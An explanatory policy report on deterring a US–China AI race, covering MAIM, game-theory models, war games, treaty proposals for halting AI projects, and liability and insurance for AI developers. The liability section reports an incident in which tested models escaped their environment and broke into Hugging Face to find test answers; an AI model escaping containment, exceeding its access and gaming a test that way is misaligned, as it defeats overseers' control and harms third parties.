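**Reassuring the rival.** A state that leads in AI can also make the future look less threatening to its rival. Mueller's examples range from technology exchanges to deliberately leaving AI projects open to attack. He argues that rewards work best when they continue only as long as both sides keep to the deal, because a one-time reward gives the recipient no reason to behave well afterwards. Governments also judge one another more by actions than by words, so a country that raced as hard as it could would struggle to convince others that its intentions were peaceful.

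These policies can conflict, because a leader cannot fully protect its data centres to deter an attack while also leaving them exposed to reassure its rival. Mueller finds some measures that avoid this problem. Better ways to trace cyberattacks make retaliation more believable without threatening anyone who does not attack. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military power that AI will bring, since this could frighten a rival into attacking. But the American government has limited control over that message, because AI companies attract investment by making dramatic predictions.

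### What governments did about nuclear programmes

The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson show from declassified records in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. In 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out Khrushchev about acting against it, but Khrushchev was not interested. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack. A State Department study had found that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks, and that an attack would probably only buy time. In the strike condition, these findings correspond to low values of both d and σ.

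Officials were also unsure that they had found all the important sites. China's first bomb, tested that October, used enriched uranium, although American analysts had expected plutonium. An attack on the plants the analysts considered most important might have missed the material China used.

Israel made the opposite choice in 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Israeli leaders feared that an Iraqi bomb would threaten their country's existence, so L was enormous. Iraq was already at war with Iran and could do little to retaliate, which kept k low. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to begin a secret, more determined programme. Inspectors discovered the full extent of that programme only after the Gulf War of 1991.

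Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, years after Stuxnet had sabotaged the programme. An early American intelligence assessment put the resulting delay at a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Iran suspended its cooperation with international inspectors soon after the strikes, and the United States and Israel attacked again in 2026. The American campaign, which Hendrycks and Khoja liken to MAIM, shows that a powerful state may be willing to attack a programme more than once, but it is weak evidence that sabotage leads to a stable standoff.

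The Iraqi and Iranian cases also suggest that an attack can make it harder to decide whether to attack again. A victim that hides its work leaves its enemies less certain about d, so they are more likely to attack needlessly or miss a real danger. An AI developer might respond to sabotage in the same way, by dispersing its computers and cutting off foreign contacts.

Unlike Iraq and Iran, the United States and China could retaliate with nuclear weapons. A closer comparison is the Soviet Union in 1969, when it was fighting border clashes with China, which had a small nuclear arsenal. That August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack on Chinese nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union never carried one out. One case cannot show that nuclear weapons would protect AI projects, especially since sabotage could be far milder than the bombing Moscow was considering.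 Still, the record of attacks on countries without nuclear weapons probably makes missile strikes on American or Chinese data centres look more likely than they are.

### Formal models of the race

Game theory is another way to study these choices, and a common starting point is the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they both cooperated. Applied to AI, it implies that both countries will race even though each would prefer that neither did.

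*Against racing to AGI* challenges this conclusion by changing the payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the situation as advocates of racing see it, then lower the value of both countries racing because that raises the risk of catastrophe. They also lower the value of racing alone, because victory may not bring dominance, and raise the value of mutual restraint, because cooperation has benefits of its own.

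| Outcome for one country | Value according to advocates of racing | Value after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Its rival races alone | 0 | 0 |

Racing is always better with the original values, but with the new ones a country does best by doing whatever its rival does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone cooperates. Each country then has to judge how likely the other is to hold back. If that probability is p, holding back is worth 5p and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), so holding back is better when p is above one-third.

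Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the values matters, but the trust required depends heavily on the exact numbers. If mutual restraint is worth 3.5 instead of 5, the order stays the same but p must exceed two-thirds. They also note that an AI catastrophe such as human extinction might be worse than a rival's victory. If a race between the two countries were worth −1, holding back would be better whatever the rival did. Much of the disagreement about racing is therefore about whether losing the race would be worse than taking part in it.

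Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that international cooperation is robustly promising, while the case for deterrence remains uncertain. Deterrence could prevent a race for a while and give people time to make AI safer. But better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers do without the large data centres that are easy to attack. Deterrence also requires every important government to understand the danger of going ahead, and the pressure to prevail over an enemy might lead countries to build AI systems that seek power. The two cannot say whether deterrence or an unrestrained race carries the higher risk of nuclear war. They also acknowledge that there are few concrete proposals for enforcing a cooperative agreement when the reward for cheating could be world dominance.

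Other recent models give less reason for optimism. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for RAND, assumes that each country weighs the advantage of being first against the risks of moving faster. According to RAND's December 2025 summary, the United States and China could end up in a prisoner's dilemma, or could decide that the risks outweigh the advantage.

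Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, gives the two countries the option of sabotage. In his simplest game, which they play only once, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but both countries sabotage each other. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and preemptive strikes, and each addition makes the competition worse. Repeated play does so even though it often helps players cooperate, since each can punish the other's betrayal in a later round. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes the accumulating risks of misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI.

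Hendrycks and colleagues hope that under MAIM the threat of sabotage will make actual attacks rare, but in Root's basic game both countries choose to attack. These results depend on assumptions about what governments want, so neither is a forecast. Nobody has measured how much Chinese or American leaders would sacrifice to be first.

### War games

In a war game, people take the roles of governments or companies and respond to a crisis as it develops. *Intelligence Rising* typically has four teams, which represent technology companies and governments such as those of China and the United States. Its developers based their published conclusions on what facilitators observed in 43 games over four years.

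Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that when governments believed they were falling behind, they sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The developers said this concern had grown over time. Companies tended to emphasise safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Disruptions to chip supplies increased instability and slowed AI progress but did not stop it.

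The attacks in these games show that people can come to see a preventive strike as reasonable once they accept that a rival is close to transformative AI, but not how often real governments would strike. The game is built around a race to advanced AI, so players, unlike a president, do not have to be persuaded that the danger is real. They also know that nobody will die if they choose badly. The 43 games are less informative than their number suggests, because they share a basic design and the conclusions rely on what the facilitators noticed and remembered.

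RAND uses a different format in its *Day After AGI* exercises. Participants play members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, and someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion. The group receives a scenario that combines an immediate crisis with signs of a larger change in AI, then recommends what the US government should do. The exercises could reveal gaps in American planning, such as missing information or unclear authority. They are less useful for predicting whether deterrence would hold, because no team responds as the Chinese leadership.

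## Sharing the power to halt AI projects among many states

When one state sabotages another's AI project, the attacker alone has judged the project dangerous, and the victim has every reason to call the sabotage aggression. If many states halted the project together, under rules its owner had accepted, that charge would be harder to make, and one government's mistake would matter less. Two detailed proposals describe how states could share this power. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, published in 2026, spreads the power to halt projects across as many countries as possible. A draft agreement by researchers at MIRI leaves most of it with the United States and China.

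### One organisation for the most powerful chips

The Multi-Sovereign strategy extends MAIM, the regime in which states hold back on AI projects because rivals would sabotage them. It is based on the view that MAIM would leave the underlying competition in place. Even if two states had equally good AI, each could gain by handing its industry, bureaucracy and army over to AI faster than the other. The strategy would therefore take most of the chips out of national control.

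States would set up an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR). It would gather most of the compute for training and running advanced models into one or a few guarded sites, starting with today's largest data centres. Research above a set amount of compute could happen only there, and that limit would fall as better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. Members would use the IOCCR's AI systems for approved purposes, and it would monitor everything those systems exchanged with the outside world. As the situation calmed, members would regain control of more compute, with quotas reflecting population and need.

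An organisation with most of the world's best AI could become a tyrant, so the proposal limits what it may do. The organisation could use advanced AI only for a few purposes, such as making AI safer and improving defences against cyberattacks and pathogens. Members would appoint its leaders for fixed terms, and a large enough minority of members could pause AI development against the leaders' wishes.

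This structure is modeled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which put French and German heavy industry under a common High Authority after the Second World War. A council of ministers could constrain the Authority, and a parliamentary assembly could dismiss it. The Community also formed quickly. Robert Schuman proposed it in May 1950, six countries signed the treaty eleven months later, and its institutions were at work by August 1952. But those six countries were on the same side of the Cold War, and none of them expected coal and steel to let it dominate the others, whereas the United States and China would be pooling the technology they are competing over.

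The IOCCR could penalize a member that broke the rules according to how serious the violation was. For a minor violation, it would cut off the member's access to the most advanced models. For a more serious one, it would cut off access to all advanced models, and for the most serious, it would reduce the member's access to compute of any kind. Heavier penalties would need approval from a larger share of members.

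The members would also share an off-switch that worked without the IOCCR. If about 30% of them voted to use it, they could remotely shut down a dangerous project's computing facilities. The 30% figure is illustrative, and the right threshold might be higher, possibly above half. As a last resort, a single state could attack a facility with missiles. The facilities would be located far from cities to limit deaths. A state would need nobody's permission to attack, so this option would still be available if someone captured the IOCCR.

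These voting rules are awkward together because the IOCCR would need broad agreement to take away a member's compute, but 30% of members could switch the same machines off. A minority that lost the first vote could still shut the machines down.

### Choosing a quorum

The author chose a low quorum so that no group of states could protect a dangerous project by refusing to act. Suppose there are 20 members who decide independently. Each votes to stop a dangerous project with probability 0.5, since the evidence may be unclear, and wrongly votes to stop a safe one with probability 0.1. If each votes to stop with probability p, the chance of reaching a quorum of k is

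P = Σ C(20, j) pʲ(1 − p)²⁰⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to 20

On average, ten members vote against a dangerous project and two vote against a safe one. A quorum of six (30% of members) stops the dangerous project about 98% of the time and the safe one about 1% of the time. A quorum of eleven, a simple majority, stops the dangerous project only 41% of the time because it requires more votes than such a project usually attracts.

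Although the error rate is only about 1% per project, the members would have a 68% chance of wrongly stopping at least one of 100 safe projects. If a project's owner threatened or bribed the members until each had only a 0.2 chance of voting to stop it, the chance of reaching the quorum of six would fall from 98% to 20%.

The greatest weakness is the assumption that members decide independently. Suppose six of the 20 belong to an alliance and always vote together. They can now stop any project they like, including a rival's harmless one. Even if they are honest and merely share one judgement, the chance of wrongly stopping a safe project rises from 1% to 10%. Raising the quorum makes abuse harder, but it also helps a bloc that wants to protect a dangerous project:

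| Quorum | Dangerous project stopped, no bloc | Safe project stopped, no bloc | Safe project stopped when a bloc of six wants it stopped | Dangerous project stopped when a bloc of six protects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 98% | 1% | 100% | 79% |
| 8 | 87% | 0.04% | 42% | 40% |
| 11 | 41% | Almost never | 1% | 3% |

A better remedy is to limit how many votes from one alliance can count. If the limit were three and the quorum stayed at six, a bloc of six would stop a safe project only 16% of the time. If no members voted as a bloc, they would still stop a dangerous project 98% of the time. But the treaty would have to list each alliance's members, and a great power could secretly buy the votes of countries that seemed unconnected.

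Members can also make the same mistake even if they aren't allied. Suppose that for 5% of safe projects, a false intelligence report reaches all 20 governments and makes each of them as likely to vote to halt the project as if it were dangerous. A quorum of six would then stop about 6% of safe projects. Members would therefore need separate sources of evidence as well as separate votes.

### A halt led by the United States and China

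*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping the most dangerous AI development, perhaps for decades, instead of moving it to a shared site. The draft treaty sets up a coalition under an Executive Council, which would at first include only the United States and China. Other countries would join the coalition, and some might later join the council. A technical body would do the daily work.

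The draft sorts training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Owner reports the run in advance, uses only approved methods and needs the consent of American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

The limit for further training of existing models would be lower, at 10²³ operations. These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and the EU's threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk is ten times that of the proposed ban.

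Countries would have 120 days to move every large group of chips into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor their use. "Large" means more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small group of hidden chips could not quickly complete a banned training run.

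Better algorithms would gradually undo this protection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would take about 1.2 × 10²² after four years, and the same 16 chips could train it in nine days. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, new approaches to general AI and better AI chips. The treaty would not last without this restriction, but such research would be much harder to police than data centres, because a few people with ordinary computers can do some of it.

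Enforcement starts with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. If those fail or there is no time for them, any member with credible evidence of a dangerous project could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes. The attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. This is close to MAIM with written rules. The rules might make it easier to recognise that a strike is limited, but they rely on a country under attack to keep its promise not to retaliate.

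### Vetoes, abuse and departures

Under the Multi-Sovereign strategy, no single state can block a decision to halt an AI project. With 20 members and a quorum of six, at least 15 would have to decline to support a halt for the project to continue. In the MIRI draft, one state can block action because the Executive Council acts only by consensus. The United States or China could refuse a surprise inspection of one of its own sites and block any finding that it had cheated.

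Neither of the two most important members could veto the other's spying or Protective Actions. The council is supposed to review each attack afterwards, but it needs consensus, so an attacker on the council could block a verdict against itself. Between these two members, the agreement would therefore still depend on the threat of sabotage.

The two powers may refuse to join unless they are given a veto. Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) observe in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that powerful states fear regimes that limit their power, because rivals might cheat or capture the institutions. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, with no veto over the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union, which expected to lose most votes, refused to give up its veto. China could raise the same objection to an off-switch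 if most of the countries controlling it were American allies.

The two proposals leave the power to halt projects open to different abuses. A minority with an off-switch could threaten to shut down a valuable project unless its owner paid them or gave way in an unrelated dispute. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body can exempt activities it considers safe, and the United States and China could together use their influence over it to win exemptions for their own companies while holding everyone else to the ban.

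Governments could also use the treaty's controls against their own citizens. In a 2026 conference version of their proposal, Scher and colleagues admit that centrally controlling chips and tracking researchers could serve an authoritarian government. They reply that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This argument is persuasive if superintelligence is near and its builders could control it. If superintelligence is decades away, people would live under surveillance for years before the surveillance prevented anything.

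Withdrawals are harder to manage than votes. MIRI's draft treaty requires a year's notice, during which the departing country must give up or disable its large clusters of chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. The country would remain subject to Protective Actions afterwards. Neither the United States nor China would be likely to dismantle a major industry to comply with a treaty it was leaving.

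Scher and colleagues suggest stronger options. The two powers could install shutdown switches in each other's data centres, or chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. Both options would discourage countries from leaving an agreement, but they would also let a rival, or anyone who stole the codes, cripple a country's computing, even during an unrelated war.

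Under the Multi-Sovereign strategy, a state that broke away would lose access to the IOCCR's models and compute. The others could switch off any chips it kept and, if that failed, bomb them. The worst case is a host country that seizes the site on its territory. If there were only one site, that country would gain nearly all the organisation's compute. With five equal sites in five countries, it would gain a fifth, but the organisation would have more places to guard. The proposed safeguards include remote shutdown and even the means to destroy the equipment, which would help only if the host's soldiers could not disable them first.

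### What broken treaties suggest about enforcement

Emery‑Xu and colleagues know of no clear case in which great powers held back a potent military technology that had no substitute. They see a stronger precedent for nonproliferation, in which a few powers keep a technology and stop it from spreading. Both proposals for halting AI projects would require more of the great powers than nonproliferation does, and three well-known treaty breaches show how such a regime could fail.

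The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran a weapons programme that employed about 40,000 people. Western governments learned only from defectors that the programme was about ten times as large as they had estimated. The first senior defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, reached Britain in 1989, fourteen years after the treaty took effect. The convention had no inspectors, so it is a poor test of a regime with many inspectors. Large numbers of AI chips should also be easier to find than germs. But a small team improving algorithms could be just as hard to detect, so the Soviet case supports the MIRI draft's offer of asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

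Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and later used chemical weapons again. Other governments knew about the violation, but Russia used its veto to protect Syria in the UN Security Council. The United States bombed a Syrian airbase in 2017, and Britain and France joined it in further strikes in 2018, but Syria did not give up its chemical weapons. With a quorum of six out of 20, Russia could not have blocked a collective response alone. Under the MIRI draft, either founding power could block the council from acting against a friendly country, leaving other members to act without it.

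North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the sanctions that followed did not stop it. An off-switch might have worked better, because it disables equipment without an invasion or years of economic pressure. But it works only on chips with a switch the owner cannot remove. A country that makes its own chips could leave the switch out, and China is trying to become self-sufficient in chips.

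A low quorum therefore addresses Syria's case but not the other two. Suppose members have a 0.7 chance of detecting a secret project and, with a low quorum, a 0.98 chance of voting to stop it once they know, and the switch has a 0.8 chance of working. Their chance of blocking the project is then about 0.55. If stopping it required a simple majority, the vote would have only a 0.41 chance of succeeding, and the chance of blocking the project would fall to 0.23. A vote that always succeeded would raise that chance only from 0.55 to 0.56.

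If domination is worth 100 to a government and obeying the rules is worth 10, it would still cheat, because a 45% chance of success is worth 45. It would comply if sharing in the benefits of advanced AI raised the value of obedience to 50. With a simple majority, however, cheating would be worth 77, and 50 would no longer be enough. The benefits members receive for staying therefore matter as much as the switch. The Multi-Sovereign strategy offers more of them, since AI development continues and members share the results. The MIRI draft can offer only existing AI, narrow applications and protection from everyone else's superintelligence, which is worth a great deal only to governments that fear superintelligence.

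### European warnings as a way to start

The Multi-Sovereign strategy assumes that Washington and Beijing are unlikely to act first. Britain, France and the EU have more to lose from a race they are unlikely to win, so the strategy calls for them to form a coalition that others can join. The coalition could start with Europe's largest economies, or just Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, and run a joint AI laboratory. Britain and France would make their nuclear forces harder for an AI-equipped enemy to neutralise. European governments would also try to build agreement that developing AI past certain points outside a common project threatens every country.

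They would then announce thresholds for intervention. One might be using AI to automate much of AI research without international oversight. Others would be vaguer, such as a country not being open enough about how it uses its compute. The thresholds would apply to every country, including the United States. Europe would begin with trade restrictions, then turn to cyberattacks and other sabotage, and the most severe step would be conventional missile strikes on data centres. The author hopes that such visible preparations would shock foreign officials and citizens into supporting cooperation while there was still time.

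The author calls this "coercive cooperation" and insists that it is a warning rather than a threat, because Europe would be protecting itself and would invite the other side to join. A government that heard talk of missiles would probably not see the difference. The pressure could strengthen politicians who wanted to race, or persuade a company's home government to hide its work. The warning may also lack credibility, because European countries rely heavily on American technology and military protection, and Washington might reasonably doubt that they would attack an American data centre.

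The most serious objection is that a missile strike could lead to nuclear war. The paper argues that it need not, since Ukraine has hit targets inside Russia without provoking a nuclear response, and France could retaliate if the United States used nuclear weapons against it. But Ukraine was already fighting an invasion, whereas a French strike on an American data centre would start a war. Deliberately vague thresholds add to the danger, because they are better suited to a first warning than to a missile strike.

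Even a small risk of nuclear war needs a large benefit to justify it. By one estimate, famine after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia would kill about 5.5 billion people. If European threats added a 0.1% chance of such a war, the expected death toll would be 5.5 million. In a world of 8 billion people, the threats would have to cut the chance of human extinction by about 0.07 percentage points to offset those deaths. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone may consider that a modest reduction. But nobody knows whether the threats would lower the risk from AI or raise it by speeding up the race.

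The author acknowledges such doubts and is unsure whether the overall approach would do more good than harm. The author has the least confidence in trying to change public opinion in other countries. Open argument is ordinary diplomacy, but heavy pressure can look like foreign interference and harden the views it was meant to soften. The author also thinks France would probably not act until AI had automated a substantial part of AI research, and expects several years to pass after that before any country gained a decisive military advantage. If a country gained that advantage sooner, the warnings would come too late.

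Europe could adopt much of the plan without the missiles. A coalition, a detailed treaty text and better ways to verify compliance would be useful if the great powers later became willing to negotiate.

### Where diplomacy stands

In late September 2026, after a three-day summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) put the next round in November. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces.

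The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report. The Chinese government calls the subject AI in its statement.

The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake, since a government alarmed by an intelligence report could ask its rival for an explanation before acting. Scher and colleagues list such hotlines among the steps governments could take immediately. In their staged plan, the United States and China would also promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals, and limits on training would come much later.

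Arms control is in a poor state to support anything more ambitious. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. They add that inspectors once told a banned Soviet missile from an identical-looking permitted one by measuring the neutrons each gave off. No comparable measurement shows whether an AI model is dangerous. They suggest it may be too early for an AI arms treaty and see more immediate promise in measures that build confidence through openness.

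Britain is attempting something along those lines. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that in September the prime minister presented Britain as an honest broker for a global agreement. On 30 November, Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to conclude while it leads the G20 group of major economies in 2027. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office lists four aims:

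- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home.

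The compact would give outsiders information about AI developers and a chance to question them, which are two of the things Bovens requires for accountability. Its four aims include neither a penalty nor a power to order a halt. Britain's chosen role also fits badly with the Multi-Sovereign strategy, because a country that threatens to sabotage American and Chinese data centres can hardly act as an honest broker between their owners. Since the G20 works by consensus, the United States, China and Russia could each block the compact. Any version that all three accept is likely to begin with incident reports and outside testing, which fall well short of a shared power to halt AI projects.

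## Liability, fines and insurance as deterrents for AI companies

Courts and regulators can already make AI companies pay, while governments are far from agreeing on a shared power to halt AI projects. Anyone injured by an AI system can sue, and US state attorneys general and the European Commission can each act without waiting for the others. Lawsuits and fines do little to restrain a government's own AI project, but private companies build most advanced AI.

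### How an expected penalty deters

In *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), Gary Becker treated breaking the law as a choice in which an offender compares the gain with the expected penalty, which is rc in the earlier deterrence condition. A 10% chance of paying $100 million and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion both carry an expected penalty of $10 million. Since catching offenders is expensive and raising a fine costs almost nothing, Becker's reasoning favours imposing large fines rarely over imposing small fines often.

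For a company to bear all the harm it causes, the penalty has to equal the harm divided by the chance that the company will have to pay. If victims of $10 million accidents win only one case in five, courts would have to award $50 million in each successful case.

Liability is attractive in a fast-moving field because nobody has to write the safety rules in advance. A company that expects to lose $10 million a year in court will spend up to that much on precautions that prevent the loss, and it knows better than any legislator which precautions work on its own systems.

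### When the harm is larger than the company

Becker's calculation fails when the offender cannot pay. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay for the full harm it causes, and Steven Shavell analysed this case in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Suppose an AI project has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of doing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But a company with $100 billion in assets can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is at most $100 million a year. It would turn down a safety programme that removed the danger for $300 million a year, even though the expected harm to society is more than three times that amount.

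The company also has no financial reason to make a catastrophe smaller. A precaution that cut the damage of the worst accident from $1 trillion to $200 billion would reduce the expected harm by $800 million a year but save the company nothing, because either accident would bankrupt it.

A company worth $1 trillion would face the whole expected loss, so the problem is worst for small developers. However, a large company can put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets, and courts seldom make a parent company pay a subsidiary's debts.

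### Proving that AI caused the harm

Victims usually have to show that the harm would not have happened without the company's conduct. If a criminal uses a chatbot to plan a cyberattack, the company can argue that the criminal would have managed without the chatbot or used a rival's model. It can also blame the criminal or the business that built a product on its model.

Civil courts generally require proof that a defendant more likely than not caused the harm, and under this standard a company can escape liability entirely. Suppose a city suffers four serious cyberattacks a year, and a new model raises the number to six. The chance that the model caused any particular attack is one in three, so every victim loses in court and the company pays nothing for the two additional attacks. If the model had raised the number to ten, the chance would be 60%, and the company could have to pay for all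 ten, including the four that would have happened anyway.

Courts could instead make the company pay a third of the damage from each of the six attacks. A 1980 decision by California's Supreme Court is a partial precedent. Women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken could not tell which manufacturer had supplied it, so the court let them recover damages from manufacturers according to each one's share of the market. A similar rule might help victims who know that an AI system was involved but not whose it was. It would also make careful developers pay for harm caused by careless ones.

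The AI company often holds the best evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing some of its models' hacking ability with their safeguards switched off. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank report, the models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. OpenAI later identified its own models as the intruders, so the basic cause was clear, but it did not agree to Hugging Face's request for a full log of what they had done. Most victims of an AI-assisted attack would start with much less evidence than Hugging Face had.

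The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. CSIS reports that most people injured by AI in Britain have to prove negligence, although the industry has no settled standard of care for a court to apply.

### Punitive damages for harm nobody could pay for

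In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way around the judgment-proof problem. No court can collect $1 trillion from a company after a catastrophe, but the carelessness that could lead to one may cause smaller accidents first. Weil wants courts to add punitive damages in those smaller cases, so that the company pays for the uninsurable risk it took.

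In the earlier example, the company ignores $900 million of the $1 billion in harm it can expect to cause. Suppose the same project also has a 10% chance each year of a $50 million accident. To recover the missing $900 million on average, a court would have to add $9 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened. The company could pay that, and it would have good reason to buy the $300 million safety programme.

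An award of $9 billion for a $50 million accident is 180 times the actual damage. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the US Supreme Court held in 2003 that few awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. At nine times the compensation, the punitive damages would be $450 million, or $45 million a year on average, which is 5% of what the method requires.

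The court would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If the real chance were 1 in 10,000 and the court assumed 1 in 1,000, it would charge the company ten times too much. The method depends on small accidents happening and being discovered, so it gives companies a strong reason to hide them and does nothing about a danger that causes no small accidents first.

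### Strict liability

Negligence law makes a company pay for harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability makes it pay however careful it was. Weil would apply strict liability to the development of dangerous AI, as American courts already do for activities such as blasting with explosives. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

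Under strict liability, courts do not have to decide what reasonable care means for a technology that its own makers do not fully understand. A company also has to account for the risk that remains after every sensible precaution, so it may decide that some projects are not worth doing.

Shavell found that strict liability can work worse than negligence when a company is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose a precaution costs $80 million a year and halves the chance of a $1 trillion accident. Under strict liability, the precaution lowers the company's expected payment from $100 million to $50 million. That saves less than the precaution costs, so the company doesn't take it. Under negligence, a company that takes the precaution owes nothing if the accident happens, so it saves the full $100 million and has reason to take it. This advantage depends on courts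 knowing which precautions to require. It also disappears if the precaution costs $200 million, because the company would then refuse it under either rule.

Another objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for much of the damage their products do but collect only part of the benefit. If a model helps researchers find a new medicine, its developer may earn only a subscription fee. Strict liability could therefore discourage useful work, or push it towards companies with little to lose.

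### What insurers cover now

Insurers could deter carelessness before anything goes wrong by charging careful companies less. Fire insurers have also encouraged precautions by helping to write building codes. Trout, who works for a start-up that insures AI risks, expects the way the AI insurance market matures to affect how safe AI is.

For now, most large insurers are protecting themselves by withdrawing cover for AI. CSIS reports that more than 60 groups of insurers have applied to exclude AI from standard business policies, and that state regulators have approved over 80% of the requests. One insurer's wording excludes any claim that involves the "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover just because someone alleged that AI was used. Some insurers have not yet used the exclusions regulators approved, and many older policies still cover AI because nobody thought to exclude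 it.

| Kind of loss | Cover in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Injury or property damage from faulty AI | Generally still available under liability policies |
| Breaches of privacy or security | Available under separate cyber policies |
| Discrimination by AI hiring tools | Available under employment policies |
| Patent infringement | Only under specialist policies |
| Actions of an AI agent that escapes control | Often unclear; the industry's main drafter of standard policies is preparing exclusions |

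Specialist insurers have started to fill the gaps in coverage, but their limits are between $25 million and $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, which is 0.03% of $1 trillion. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion in a copyright settlement, which its insurance did not fully cover.

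Insurers have reason to be cautious because they can't see how customers use AI, and past losses are a poor guide to future ones. Air Canada lost 812 Canadian dollars over its chatbot's false statement, while Anthropic's settlement was more than a million times larger. One fault in a popular model could also produce thousands of claims at once, and insurers rely on most customers not claiming at the same time.

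The shortage of AI insurance may prove temporary. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think fears about insurability are exaggerated, since insurers already pay some AI claims and a separate market will develop, as one did for cyberattacks. Such a market may well develop for ordinary business losses, but that would not create one for trillion-dollar losses.

### Compulsory insurance

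Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, wants governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as they do for nuclear plants. Compulsory insurance addresses the judgment-proof problem because the insurer can pay damages that the company can't afford.

Mandatory insurance strengthens deterrence only if the cover is larger than the company's own assets. Suppose the law required every developer to carry $20 billion of insurance against a catastrophe with a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year. A start-up with $1 billion in assets could expect to pay $1 million a year without insurance and about $20 million a year in premiums with it, which would give it a much stronger reason to be careful. A company with $100 billion in assets already has more than the required cover at stake, so the requirement would add nothing to what it could lose. The company might even become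 less careful if its premium did not depend on its conduct.

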